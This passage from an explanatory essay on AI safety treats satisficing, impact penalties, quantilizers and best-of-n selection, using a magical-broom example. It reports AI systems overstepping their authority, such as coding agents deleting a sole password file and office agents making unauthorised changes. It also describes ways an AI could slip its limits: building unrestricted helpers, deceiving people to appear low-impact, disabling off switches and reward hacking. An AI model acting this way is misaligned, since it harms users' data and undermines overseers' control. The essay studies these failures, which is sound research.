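A few months later, in *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong tried to measure how much information a helper processes. An agent is about to fall asleep and wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors. It can program a robot to open one door, and an announcement will give the right number once the agent is asleep. A robot that listens to the announcement always succeeds, while one that ignores it succeeds 1 percent of the time. If guards stood at the doors, a robot without weapons would have to process more information to persuade them, but one with a large enough bomb could ignore where they stood. Armstrong hoped to build a scale from such cases but expected the attempt to fail without some further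 idea. The scale would also be awkward for safety, because the robot with the bomb would do the most harm while processing the least information.

Formal proof could help enforce a ban if someone managed to write one. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin proposes requiring a self-modifying program to attach to each modification a proof that the change preserves a stated property. A designer might be able to state such a property exactly for the broom's own planning code, for instance that every search stops at the first acceptable plan, but no comparable statement exists for employees, corporations and rocks.

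Designers could also give the AI several targets. A broom that must have a high probability of filling the cauldron and a high probability of keeping the floor dry cannot become a maximiser of the first target alone, because it would then miss the second. In the replies to his 2011 post, Armstrong answered that the targets can be combined into one score, based on whichever target the agent is furthest from meeting, and that the agent could then become a maximiser of that score. That maximiser would at least try to keep the floor dry. A commenter thought that as the targets grew into the hundreds, an AI would find it increasingly hard to meet them all while ruining something people care about. This may be so, but the designers would then be back to listing what Mickey values.

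Limits on the AI's own resources have the same problem as the ban. An AI told to finish its job within a certain number of computing steps can use a few of them to create a helper that has no such limit. Armstrong therefore saw more promise in restricting how much influence the AI has on the world, whether directly or through something it has built. The broom could then make a helper, but not one that changed much. He warned that this too might fail if the definition of influence had a loophole, since the helper could still exploit it.

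## Adding a penalty for side effects or effort

Armstrong hoped to restrict how much an AI changes the world while it works. Penalizing the broom for its effort is cruder but much easier to write. In the earlier example, where the broom is 0.99 sure of success after the first filling, the penalty could be 0.0005 for each further bucket.

| Extra buckets | Probability of success | Total price | Score |
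|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0010 | 0.9989 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.0015 | 0.99849 |

Even a maximiser now stops after two extra buckets, because the penalty for the third would be more than five times what it adds. The exact size of the penalty hardly matters. At a billionth per bucket, the maximiser would stop after seven, because the gains shrink towards zero while the penalty stays the same. The series of better plans therefore ends without any threshold, provided that the designers penalise every kind of action that can raise the probability. If they penalise carrying buckets but forget to penalise looking at the gauge, the broom may go on looking.

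A price on effort doesn't rule out harmful shortcuts such as the forged paperclip order. Suppose the careful pour takes twenty trips to the well at 0.0005 each, while the broom can flood the workshop by pulling one lever on the millpond's sluice, at the same price. The scores are then

careful pour: 0.96 − 20 × 0.0005 = 0.95
flood: 0.9999 − 0.0005 = 0.9994

Before the designers added the effort penalty, flooding the floor scored 0.0399 higher than keeping it dry. With the penalty, flooding scores 0.0494 higher, and a larger penalty would widen the gap because keeping the floor dry takes extra work. To protect the floor, the designers have to penalize the damage itself.

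### The least disruptive plan that passes

The threshold rule leaves room for this because it doesn't rank the plans it accepts. Let *I*(*a*) be an *impact* score, which measures how much plan *a* changes the world beyond what the job needs. The combined rule is

choose the plan *a* with the smallest *I*(*a*) among those with P(full | *a*) ≥ 0.95

Here are the four plans from the earlier table again, with invented impact scores.

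| Plan | Probability of success | Impact | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-fill | 0.50 | 1 | not acceptable |
| Careful pour | 0.96 | 2 | chooses it |
| Pour and check | 0.99 | 3 | acceptable, but more impact |
| Flood | 0.9999 | 500 | acceptable, but far more impact |

The broom pours carefully and stops. The threshold keeps it from choosing the half-fill just because that plan disturbs less, and the impact score rules out the flood.

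The combined rule tends to choose plans that barely pass. Pour and check would prevent three failures in every hundred jobs, but the broom rejects it because its impact is one point higher. If the broom's forecasts contain errors, some plans it rates just above 0.95 actually fall below that threshold, so the broom may succeed less often than it forecasts.

The combined rule doesn't help when the bucket leaks, because the flood is then the only acceptable plan.

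One variant measures success against the best available plan instead of a fixed number. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the assigned task first and then reduces side effects within a *slack*, an allowed loss of task performance. With a slack of 0.04, the broom would accept any plan whose probability of success is within 0.04 of the highest. If the bucket leaks and the millpond is dry, the highest is 0.90, so the broom pours and checks, whereas no plan would meet the 95 percent rule. If the bucket leaks but the millpond is full, flooding has the highest probability, 0.9999, and is again the only acceptable plan. To know which plans the slack allows, the broom must also search for the one most likely to succeed, which the threshold rule did not require.

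### Why robots can use such a rule

Robotics engineers use a rule of the same form, called *chance-constrained planning*. The planner considers only plans that have at least a set probability of meeting some requirement, and picks the one that minimizes a quantity such as fuel use or travel time. A drone might take the shortest route on which its chance of hitting a wall is below 1 percent.

Related methods set a tolerance on the main task instead of a probability. In *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022), a household robot had to monitor something, avoid a certain region and reach a goal. The robot entered the region despite a penalty when monitoring had no tolerance, but went around it when monitoring had some. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) tested tolerances of one millimetre and one centimetre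 on how closely a robot's hand followed its path. A larger tolerance could improve a secondary task while temporarily making the hand less accurate.

These methods work because the engineers have already settled the questions that are hard for the broom. A robot can measure fuel, time and distance. It chooses only among routes and arm movements, so it can't choose to hire a helper or seize a factory. Much of its uncertainty comes from sensors and motors whose errors people have measured.

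The drone's probability threshold protects safety, and the quantity it minimizes affects only efficiency, so a mistake in that quantity wastes some fuel. A mistake in the broom's impact score could flood the workshop, because the broom's threshold protects only the job and the score has to protect everything else.

### What counts as a change to the world

In MIRI's transcript of Yudkowsky's Stanford talk, the broom scores 1 minus its impact if the cauldron is full, and 0 minus its impact if the cauldron is empty. Yudkowsky discussed two ways of calculating that impact, both of which fail.

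Suppose the broom models the world as a network of variables joined by cause and effect, and its impact is the number of variables it disturbs. For a simple broom this seems to work, because pouring a bucket changes the water level and little else. Then the broom learns Newton's law of gravitation and realises that every particle it moves pulls on all the others. Yudkowsky estimated that his hand was accelerating the moon by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared. Every plan now disturbs every variable, so all plans incur the same penalty, and the combined rule would rank the careful pour and the flood equally.

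Arbital's *Low impact* points out that designers could miss this failure in early tests. The measure might work on a system with a simple picture of the world, but it would stop working once the system had learned more physics, when it might be too capable to switch off.

Yudkowsky's other attempt measures how far each variable moves. It compares the world after plan *a* with the world after doing nothing, written ∅:

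*I*(*a*) = Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ(*a*) − *x*ᵢ(∅)‖

The pull on the moon now adds almost nothing to the penalty. But an AI told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible would have a reason to make sure that the patients still die, because a lower death rate is a large change. Researchers call this *offsetting*. Chaotic systems are another problem. If any action leads to completely different weather a year later, the AI will be penalized for moving the air whatever it does, so the penalty gives it no reason to limit how it moves the air. An AI could also lower its penalty by making the world look as though it had done nothing, for instance by deceiving people about its actions. In Arbital's most extreme example, the AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything in the state it would otherwise have been in.

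A designer could exempt the consequences of finishing the job from the penalty, such as people noticing that their cars are pink or Mickey taking a bath in the water. But if the AI paints the cars with tiny machines that copy themselves, the copying is also a consequence of the job. According to Arbital, it is hard to permit the first kind of consequence and forbid the second without specifying which ones are good, which measuring impact was meant to avoid.

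Armstrong noticed another weakness in the comparison with doing nothing. Suppose each of two brooms would take over the whole job if the other failed to act. Each calculates that the workshop would end up in much the same state without it, so each assigns itself almost no impact, even though together they flood the room. A broom that has built a spare could reason the same way.

An impact measure that is unsuitable for choosing plans could still help people check them. Arbital suggests that the AI could list the largest effects of its plan for its operators, who would decide which ones to allow. If the first item were a metre of water on the floor, Mickey could object without a theory of impact, provided he was awake to read the list.

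### A world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to define low impact in a way that would hold even for a very powerful AI. Their AI maximises

*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* scores the job, *R* is the penalty for impact and *μ* sets how much the penalty matters. They put an upper limit on *u*, and made it fairly easy to come close to that limit, so that the AI could not justify a huge penalty with a huge success.

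Their baseline was the world in which the AI never switches on. To give that world some probability, they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. *X* means that the signal gets through, and ¬*X* means that it doesn't. The AI has low impact if the future given *X* is much like the future given ¬*X*.

Every particle might differ between these futures, so Armstrong and Levinstein compared only a long list of large-scale facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is one possible set of values for the whole list,

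*R* = max over *V* of |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | ¬*X*)|

The list might need millions or billions of entries. The idea is that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. Because the formula compares probabilities, it also partly addresses the problem of chaos. If the AI's choice of breakfast for one voter happens to swing an election in a way nobody could have predicted, the probabilities barely change and the penalty is almost zero.

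They also proposed measuring whether anyone could later detect that the AI had been on. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace in any record probably had little impact. So the AI could estimate how much data about the future an ideal observer would need before the evidence favored one answer by ten to one. (In a penalty the scale has to run backwards, so that quick detection costs more.)

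The weak point of the formula is *μ*. The formula gives the following choices among the four plans when *R* is the invented impact score, the expected value of *u* is the probability of success, and doing nothing scores 0.

| Value of *μ* | What the broom does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.00002 | Floods the workshop |
| 0.00002 to 0.03 | Pours and checks |
| 0.03 to 0.46 | Pours carefully |
| 0.46 to 0.50 | Half-fills |
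| Above 0.50 | Nothing |

In this example, most values of *μ* below 0.5 are safe, but only because the flood's invented score is so high. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very large *μ* and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warned that the AI might do nothing useful for a million steps, and the next step might skip the safe range. There might even be no safe range. News that the AI had done something could alone affect economic policy or later AI development, so any useful action might count as a large impact.

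The combined rule avoids this problem because it has no *μ*. It uses only the order of the impact scores, so doubling them all would not change the result. But it allows whatever impact is needed to reach 95 percent, whereas the formula with a moderate *μ* rules out the flood even when the bucket leaks.

Armstrong and Levinstein's best idea for permitting wanted effects is to compare the AI's success with the same success achieved without it. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if it never switches on. A year later, its owners announce whether the stock beat all the others. The AI then has to keep the world in which its pick won similar to the world in which a random pick won, which would happen one time in a thousand. It can make a winning pick more likely without penalty, but it is penalized for any other noticeable change.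 A broom could likewise compare its own full cauldron with one that Mickey had filled by hand. It would then have no reason to empty the cauldron again to hide what it had done.

They did not claim to have solved the problem. The AI calculates *R* using its own probabilities, and an AI that can edit itself might change how it estimates them. Several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They also noted that a designer who keeps patching such a scheme will stop when no new objections come to mind, which may happen before the scheme is safe.

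### Sushi, vases and random goals

In 2018, researchers began testing impact measures in *gridworlds*, small grids in which an agent moves one step at a time. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) split the design of an impact measure into two choices, which world to compare with and how to measure the difference. At each step, their agent receives its task reward minus *β* times the difference, where *β* has the same role as *μ*.

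Their measure, *relative reachability*, asks how many situations the agent has put out of reach. Let *R*(*s*; *y*) be 1 if the agent is already in situation *y*, close to 1 if it can get there from *s* quickly, and 0 if it never can. With *N* possible situations, the difference between the current situation *s* and the baseline *s*′ is

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σ over *y* of max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

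Suppose a room holds several vases, and speed doesn't matter, so every situation is either reachable or not. An agent that breaks one vase loses all the situations in which that vase is whole, which are half of the total, so *d* is 0.5. Breaking two vases gives 0.75 and breaking three gives 0.875. This improves on an older measure, which depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline and so gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. But the new penalty levels off quickly, so an agent that had broken several vases would have little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some situations more weight than others, which could help if someone supplied the weights.

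Two of their gridworlds show why the baseline matters. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner while the agent walks to its goal. In the other, the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The table gives the results for the version of relative reachability that counts the time needed to reach each situation.

| The agent compares the present with | Sushi | Vase |
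|---|---|---|
| The starting situation | takes the dish away from the diner | saves the vase |
| A world in which it never acted | leaves the dish alone | saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| A world in which it skipped only its latest action | leaves the dish alone | saves the vase |

The agent in the first row prevents changes made by others as well as its own. The agent that puts the vase back does so because the vase would have been broken if the agent had never acted, a fault called offsetting. A broom with the same baseline might empty the cauldron at five past one. Comparing the effects of taking each action with the effects of skipping it avoided both faults, as long as the agent also looked ahead to delayed effects.

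This baseline still depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent would get no extra penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Their exact method also required comparing every pair of situations, which is impractical outside a gridworld.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured what the agent could still achieve instead of where it could still go. They gave it a set of extra goals that it did not have to pursue. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent could expect on extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Then

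Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|
Reward = task reward − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

An agent that breaks expensive equipment is less able to pursue many goals, probably including the one its designers really wanted. The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

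They tested the agent in five gridworlds. It had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a vase back on a belt after saving it, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. With a perfect model of the gridworld, the agent passed all five tests. An agent without a penalty failed the first three, and the earlier form of relative reachability failed the off switch and vase tests. The extra goals were random, and five were enough for good behaviour.

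The penalty again had to be the right size. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any of its extra goals, and the penalty for finishing was exactly *λ*. The net reward for finishing was 1 − *λ*, and with *λ* above 1 the agent never finished.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced larger and more complicated test worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. It described side effects as a large and unsolved problem. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) reported that an agent that preserved its ability to pursue just one random goal could complete four kinds of SafeLife task and avoid many side effects. Researchers still use parts of this work. For example, the agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares each action with inaction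 and is penalized only for changes that make things worse.

None of this lets designers score an AI's impact in an office or a city. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says that the existing measures apply only to fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require information about the state of the world that an agent in an open setting doesn't have.

### Side effects of agents that write email and code

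More recent tests of language-model agents mostly replace the general measure with a list of what the agent may change. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven models each carried out 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the testers specified which changes the user had authorised, and a program compared these with every change the agent made. Offsetting doesn't help an agent in this test, because cancelling a meeting and then restoring it would count as two changes.

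The agents met the goal in 89.2 percent of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2 percent. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorised change, but that figure includes runs on 45 ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "the" email from Alice when there are two. On those, the program counted the goal as met whatever the agent did and counted any change before asking as a violation. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1 percent.

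An agent's success rate was a poor predictor of how much else it changed. GPT-5.4 met the goal 88.1 percent of the time and made unauthorised changes in 7.5 percent of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal 87.6 percent of the time but made unauthorised changes in 23.9 percent of runs.

Coding agents show the same behaviour with higher stakes. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, describe a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and one was the only copy of the passwords for a working system. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, deleted all five. Across matched tasks, it exceeded its authority in none of the runs when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1 percent when the testers removed that statement. *SNARE* (2026) built on this work and searched more actively for situations that provoke such behaviour, finding it in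 19.51 percent of harmless coding tasks.

These agents can evidently respect a written boundary. But a user who has to list everything the agent must leave alone again has to write out Mickey's values. Having the agent ask permission is more practical. Qu and colleagues found rates of 0.2 to 4.5 percent for OpenHands, a product that asks before continuing, and 5.4 to 27.7 percent for three products that give the agent more freedom. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent depending on the product that ran it.

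Asking for confirmation can make agents less successful, though. In a smaller trial, *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that a policy of asking before making changes cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent for three models but lowered their success by 13 to 17 percentage points. The combined rule would allow such a trade only while success stayed above 95 percent, and these agents averaged 89 percent without the policy. *HarvestBench* (2026) examines a similar trade by testing whether an agent will use fuel to avoid killing animals that its instructions never mention.

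### How low is low enough?

Even with a good impact score, the combined rule is flawed because it tells the broom to make its impact as small as possible, and the broom can nearly always make it slightly smaller. After pouring the water carefully, it could wipe up the drips, then dry the cloth, then smooth out its footprints on the path to the well. If each step lowers the score a little, the broom again has an endless series of better plans, now for reducing its impact rather than for becoming more certain.

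Arbital warns that this pressure is likely to break an impact measure with even a subtle flaw. Suppose that a thousand plans are at least 95 percent likely to succeed, and the measure wrongly gives a disastrous one the lowest impact score. A broom that minimizes this score will choose that plan every time, even if it has no wish to cheat.

Arbital's answer is to get the impact fairly low and regard that as good enough. The broom would then have two thresholds, for example

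P(full | *a*) ≥ 0.95 and *I*(*a*) ≤ 5

The careful pour and the pour-and-check plan both pass, and the flood fails. Neither threshold gives the broom a reason to keep improving. The two thresholds also handle the leaky bucket better than the combined rule does. With that bucket, the two careful plans are too unreliable and the flood has too much impact, so the broom finds no acceptable plan and can wake Mickey.

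The impact limit must also account for chance. Suppose the careful pour has a small probability *q* of bursting a pipe and flooding the room. Its average impact is 2(1 − *q*) + 500*q*, which stays below 5 as long as *q* is below about 0.006. A designer who considers one flood in 170 jobs too many could limit the probability of a flood directly, with a far stricter standard than 95 percent. A limit on average impact can also be too strict. If the measure assigns enormous scores to extremely unlikely events, no plan may pass, and Arbital describes a penalty under which an AI would spend all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of vast impact.

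With two thresholds, the selection problem returns because several plans can pass both. The choice matters less, though, because a passing plan can do serious harm only if the impact measure failed to detect that harm. If one passing plan in a thousand is a disaster, choosing among them with equal odds selects it one time in a thousand, whereas the minimizing broom selected it every time. But a flaw in the measure might allow hundreds of versions of the same disaster to pass, just as the paperclip maker could seize its neighbours' factories in 1,023 ways.

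## Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better ordinary plans

Those 1,023 seizures swamp the harmless plans only because the selector gives every plan equal weight. In a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed an agent that instead weights each plan by how ordinary it is. The weights could come from how likely a person is to take each action, according to MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015). Together the weights form a *base distribution*, γ. If people who need paperclips would seize the neighbouring factories one time in a million, all 1,023 ways of doing so share that one millionth. Splitting the quiet plan into a version for each starting minute no longer changes the odds either, because the versions share the original plan's weight.

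Taylor's agent, the *quantilizer*, ranks plans by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, and draws one plan from it at random, in proportion to the plans' weights. A 0.01-quantilizer draws from the best 1 percent of ordinary plans. With *q* = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as *q* falls towards 0 it approaches a maximiser that considers only plans with some weight in that distribution.

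Here are the broom's four plans again, with invented weights.

| Plan | Probability of success | Weight | Chance with *q* = 0.1 | Chance with *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.9999 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Pour and check | 0.99 | 0.099999 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 |
| Careful pour | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-fill | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Flooding still ranks first among the plans, but it makes up only a tiny part of the top 10 percent, or even the top 1 percent, so the broom nearly always pours and checks.

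### The bound on harm

Let *Q*(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer picks plan *a*. Removing the lower-ranked plans leaves weights that add up to *q*, and dividing them by *q* makes them add up to 1 again. No plan's probability therefore grows by more than a factor of 1/*q*:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*) / *q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* does and the utility function leaves out. If harm is never negative, multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all plans gives

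Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the agent drew a plan from the base distribution without ranking the plans first. If one ordinary plan in a million floods the workshop and *q* is 0.01, the risk of a flood is at most one in ten thousand.

The bound holds even if nobody writes down *c*. An impact measure protects only against harms it detects, whereas the quantilizer's bound covers every kind of harm that is rare among ordinary plans, including those Mickey never thought of. MIRI gives the example of an AI that lowers cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness. The plan might score well, but few people would try it, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it. A better search doesn't weaken the bound, because it can change which plans rank highest but can't raise any plan's probability by more than a factor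 of 1/*q*.

Taylor also showed that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility. If the limit is to hold for every possible kind of harm, it must hold when all the harm is in a single plan, so the agent can never raise any plan's probability by more than a factor of 1/*q*. Under that restriction, it does best by raising the probabilities of the highest-ranked plans as far as allowed and dropping the rest. Skipping the very top plans, a little like aiming for about 95 percent, would lower the expected utility without changing the limit on harm, though it would help if the harm happened to be concentrated in those plans.

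Arbital describes the same behaviour as a response to an adversary who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, but only ones that would be improbable if the agent did nothing unusual. If the agent aims for one unlikely outcome, the adversary may be able to ruin it. The quantilizer therefore spreads its choices over many good outcomes and avoids aiming for too narrow a set, even when it expects a narrower set to score higher.

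### The same bound for the 95 percent rule

A broom that follows the threshold rule can borrow this protection if, like the paperclip maker that started from ordinary plans, it draws them one at a time and carries out the first acceptable one. The earlier ratio *b*/(*a* + *b*) then has a bound of the same form as Taylor's:

P(flood | acceptable) = P(flood and acceptable) / P(acceptable) ≤ P(flood) / P(acceptable)

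Suppose again that one ordinary plan in a million floods the workshop. If 20 percent of ordinary plans are acceptable, the risk rises at most fivefold, to five in a million. If only one plan in 100,000 is acceptable, the risk could be as high as one in ten.

This broom is a quantilizer whose *q* is the share of ordinary plans with at least a 95 percent chance of success. Taylor's agent has a fixed *q*, so its chance of success varies with the job. Under the threshold rule, *q* has no fixed lower limit and shrinks on harder jobs, because fewer ordinary plans reach 95 percent.

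| Share of ordinary plans that reach 95 percent | Highest flood risk, 95 percent rule | Highest flood risk, 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 5 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

On the easy job, the 95 percent rule has a bound twenty times lower than the quantilizer's, because it draws from the top 20 percent of plans rather than the top 1 percent. On the hardest job, the rule's guarantee is nearly useless. The quantilizer's guarantee is unchanged there, but only about one in a thousand of the plans it picks would reach 95 percent.

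The broom can notice when it is in the dangerous case. On the easy job it finds an acceptable plan after five draws on average, and on the hardest after 100,000. A designer could therefore stop the search after, say, 100 draws. The broom can choose a flood only if a flood is among those draws, so the risk is at most

100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001

however hard the job is. On the easy job the limit almost never matters. On the hardest, the broom finds an acceptable plan about one time in a thousand and otherwise wakes Mickey.

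### Why a quantilizer seldom becomes a maximiser

An ordinary satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser because the change meets its target, and its rule doesn't limit how often it makes that choice. A quantilizer could also choose a plan that hands the job to a maximiser, but only with limited probability. If one ordinary plan in a million hands the job over, a 0.01-quantilizer will do so at most one time in ten thousand. MIRI points out that maximising can be a very effective way to satisfice without being an effective way to quantilize. Quantilizing requires spreading choices over a range of plans, and a maximiser would concentrate on one.

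Arbital treats this as progress towards reflective stability, and it is the quantilizer's main improvement on the threshold rule alone. The protection still depends on how the plans are weighted. A plan to hand over to a maximiser has high expected utility, so it is likely to fall in the top fraction and have its probability multiplied by the full factor of 100. People who write software routinely build search programs. If one ordinary plan in 200 involved an open-ended search program, the upper bound on the probability that a 0.01-quantilizer would choose such a plan would be one half.

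### Where the guarantee runs out

A 0.01-quantilizer can multiply the risk in ordinary plans by up to 100, which is harmless only if that risk is tiny. If one ordinary plan in a thousand floods the workshop, the chance that the quantilizer picks a plan that floods it can be as high as one in ten. Designers also can't get the guarantee by giving every possible plan the same weight, because Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking results cover quantilizers that do this. The weights have to treat seizing a factory as rarer than running one.

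A quantilizer may be dangerous even when its base distribution is safe on average. Suppose that half of ordinary plans have remote effects worth +1,000 and the other half have effects worth −1,000, none of which the utility function counts. For someone who picks an ordinary plan at random, these effects average to zero. A quantilizer may draw only from the bad half, losing the benefits that would have offset the harm. Its bound still holds, but is now 1/*q* times a very large number. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

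Repeated choices can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the workshop floods only if three sluice gates are all open, and an ordinary worker leaves each one open one time in a hundred, independently of the others. The base risk is one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer that treats each gate as a separate job may leave each open one time in ten, so the risk of a flood can reach one in a thousand, a thousandfold increase even though the bound for each job is tenfold. For *m* choices that do harm only in combination, the factor can be as high as (1/*q*)^*m*. If each choice does its own separate damage, the expected total stays within 1/*q* times the ordinary total.

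Ranking complete plans for all three gates would restore the tenfold limit. But for a job with thousands of steps, the broom would have to generate and judge plans of that length before starting, and it would lose much of its ability to respond to surprises.

The inequality *Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q* also limits the chance of choosing a good plan. If one ordinary research plan in a billion leads to a cure for some disease, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most one time in ten million. A *q* of one billionth could make the cure likely, but would allow a billionfold increase in harm. Arbital makes a similar point about the long run, where a quantilizer would tend to fall short of good futures that are very improbable as things stand. MIRI mentions a variant called "targeted-impact" quantilization, which might bring more of the benefits of maximising by limiting impact in only one chosen domain. In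 *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn could not see how it differed from the ordinary version.

### Tests in three simulated games

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined how much the guarantee is worth when the stated goal omits something. His agent learns from human demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. The designer's true score is *U* + *I*, where *U* is the stated part and *I* the unstated part. If *I* is never positive and averages no lower than −*k* in the demonstrations, a quantilizer's true score averages at least

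E[*U*] − *k*/*q*

In Mickey's case, if a flood carries a penalty of 10 and one in a million ordinary plans causes a flood, *k* is 0.00001. A 0.01-quantilizer can therefore lose at most 0.001 on average, while a maximiser that floods the workshop loses 10.

Carey proved that quantilizing doesn't give the best guarantee if the unstated part can also be very good. When unstated harm and benefit are both unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee, for much the same reason as in the example with remote effects. When harm is limited but benefit isn't, either imitating or maximising guarantees more than quantilizing does.

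He gave agents in three simulated games a stated goal that was easy to satisfy in the wrong way. In *Mountain Car*, he rewarded a car for being far to the right, when the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. In *Hopper*, he rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, when the aim was to keep hopping. In *Video Pinball*, he rewarded the game's own score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. He counted this as cheating. The maximisers exploited all three goals. The car parked on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the human runs that scored highest on the stated goal.

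The quantilizers beat the maximisers in every game, but they beat plain imitation only in *Hopper*, where a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including *Video Pinball*, where theory predicted the best result because it was the only game in which the guarantee applied. Carey points out that his networks only approximated a quantilizer and learned from a limited sample of human play. The top 1 percent of the 3,835 *Hopper* runs is about 38 runs. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. The results mainly support quantilizing a bad goal rather than maximising it.

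### Picking the best of *n* answers

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. Language models have made a similar method, *best-of-n* sampling, easy to build, because a model trained on human writing can supply a rough base distribution. Under the usual definition, given in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a language model writes *n* answers and a second program, the *reward model*, picks the one it scores highest.

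The harm bound also holds for best-of-*n*. A bad answer can be chosen only if it is among the *n* drafts, so its chance of being chosen is at most *n* times its chance of appearing in a single draft. Best-of-100 thus has the same worst-case factor as a 0.01-quantilizer, but it distributes the increase differently. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every answer in the top 1 percent by 100 and never picks a lower one. Best-of-100 multiplies the probability of the very best answer by nearly 100, of an answer at the edge of the top 1 percent by about 37, and of one at the edge of the top 5 percent by about 0.6.

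*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of what happens as selection becomes stronger. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rarest and least acceptable answer ranks first. Applying both methods to these numbers gives the following average acceptability.

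| *n* (or 1/*q*) | Quantilizer | Best-of-*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.860 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.808 |
| 50 | 0.400 | 0.582 |
| 100 | 0.400 | 0.466 |

Mild selection helps by removing the mediocre answer, but stronger selection favors the bad one, and once *q* is down to 0.02 the quantilizer picks nothing else. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes the same rise and fall as a common trend in best-of-*n* sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the *hacking threshold* and offers an algorithm for finding it. The algorithm located the point exactly in a constructed example where the true reward was known, but in practice designers don't know the true reward.

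*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different formal model. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect goal causes a catastrophe unless its designers have supplied an astronomical amount of information about what they want. If they restrict its capabilities enough, it can pursue the same imperfect goal and do better than an agent with no information about what they want.

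The usual way of choosing *n* ties the strength of selection to computing power, so a faster computer makes the agent more extreme. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) reports that methods that search for high scores often give worse answers as computing power grows. Its alternative, QAlign, uses extra computing power to sample more accurately from a fixed target distribution. A faster computer would make a broom built this way follow that distribution more closely, without pushing it toward more drastic plans.

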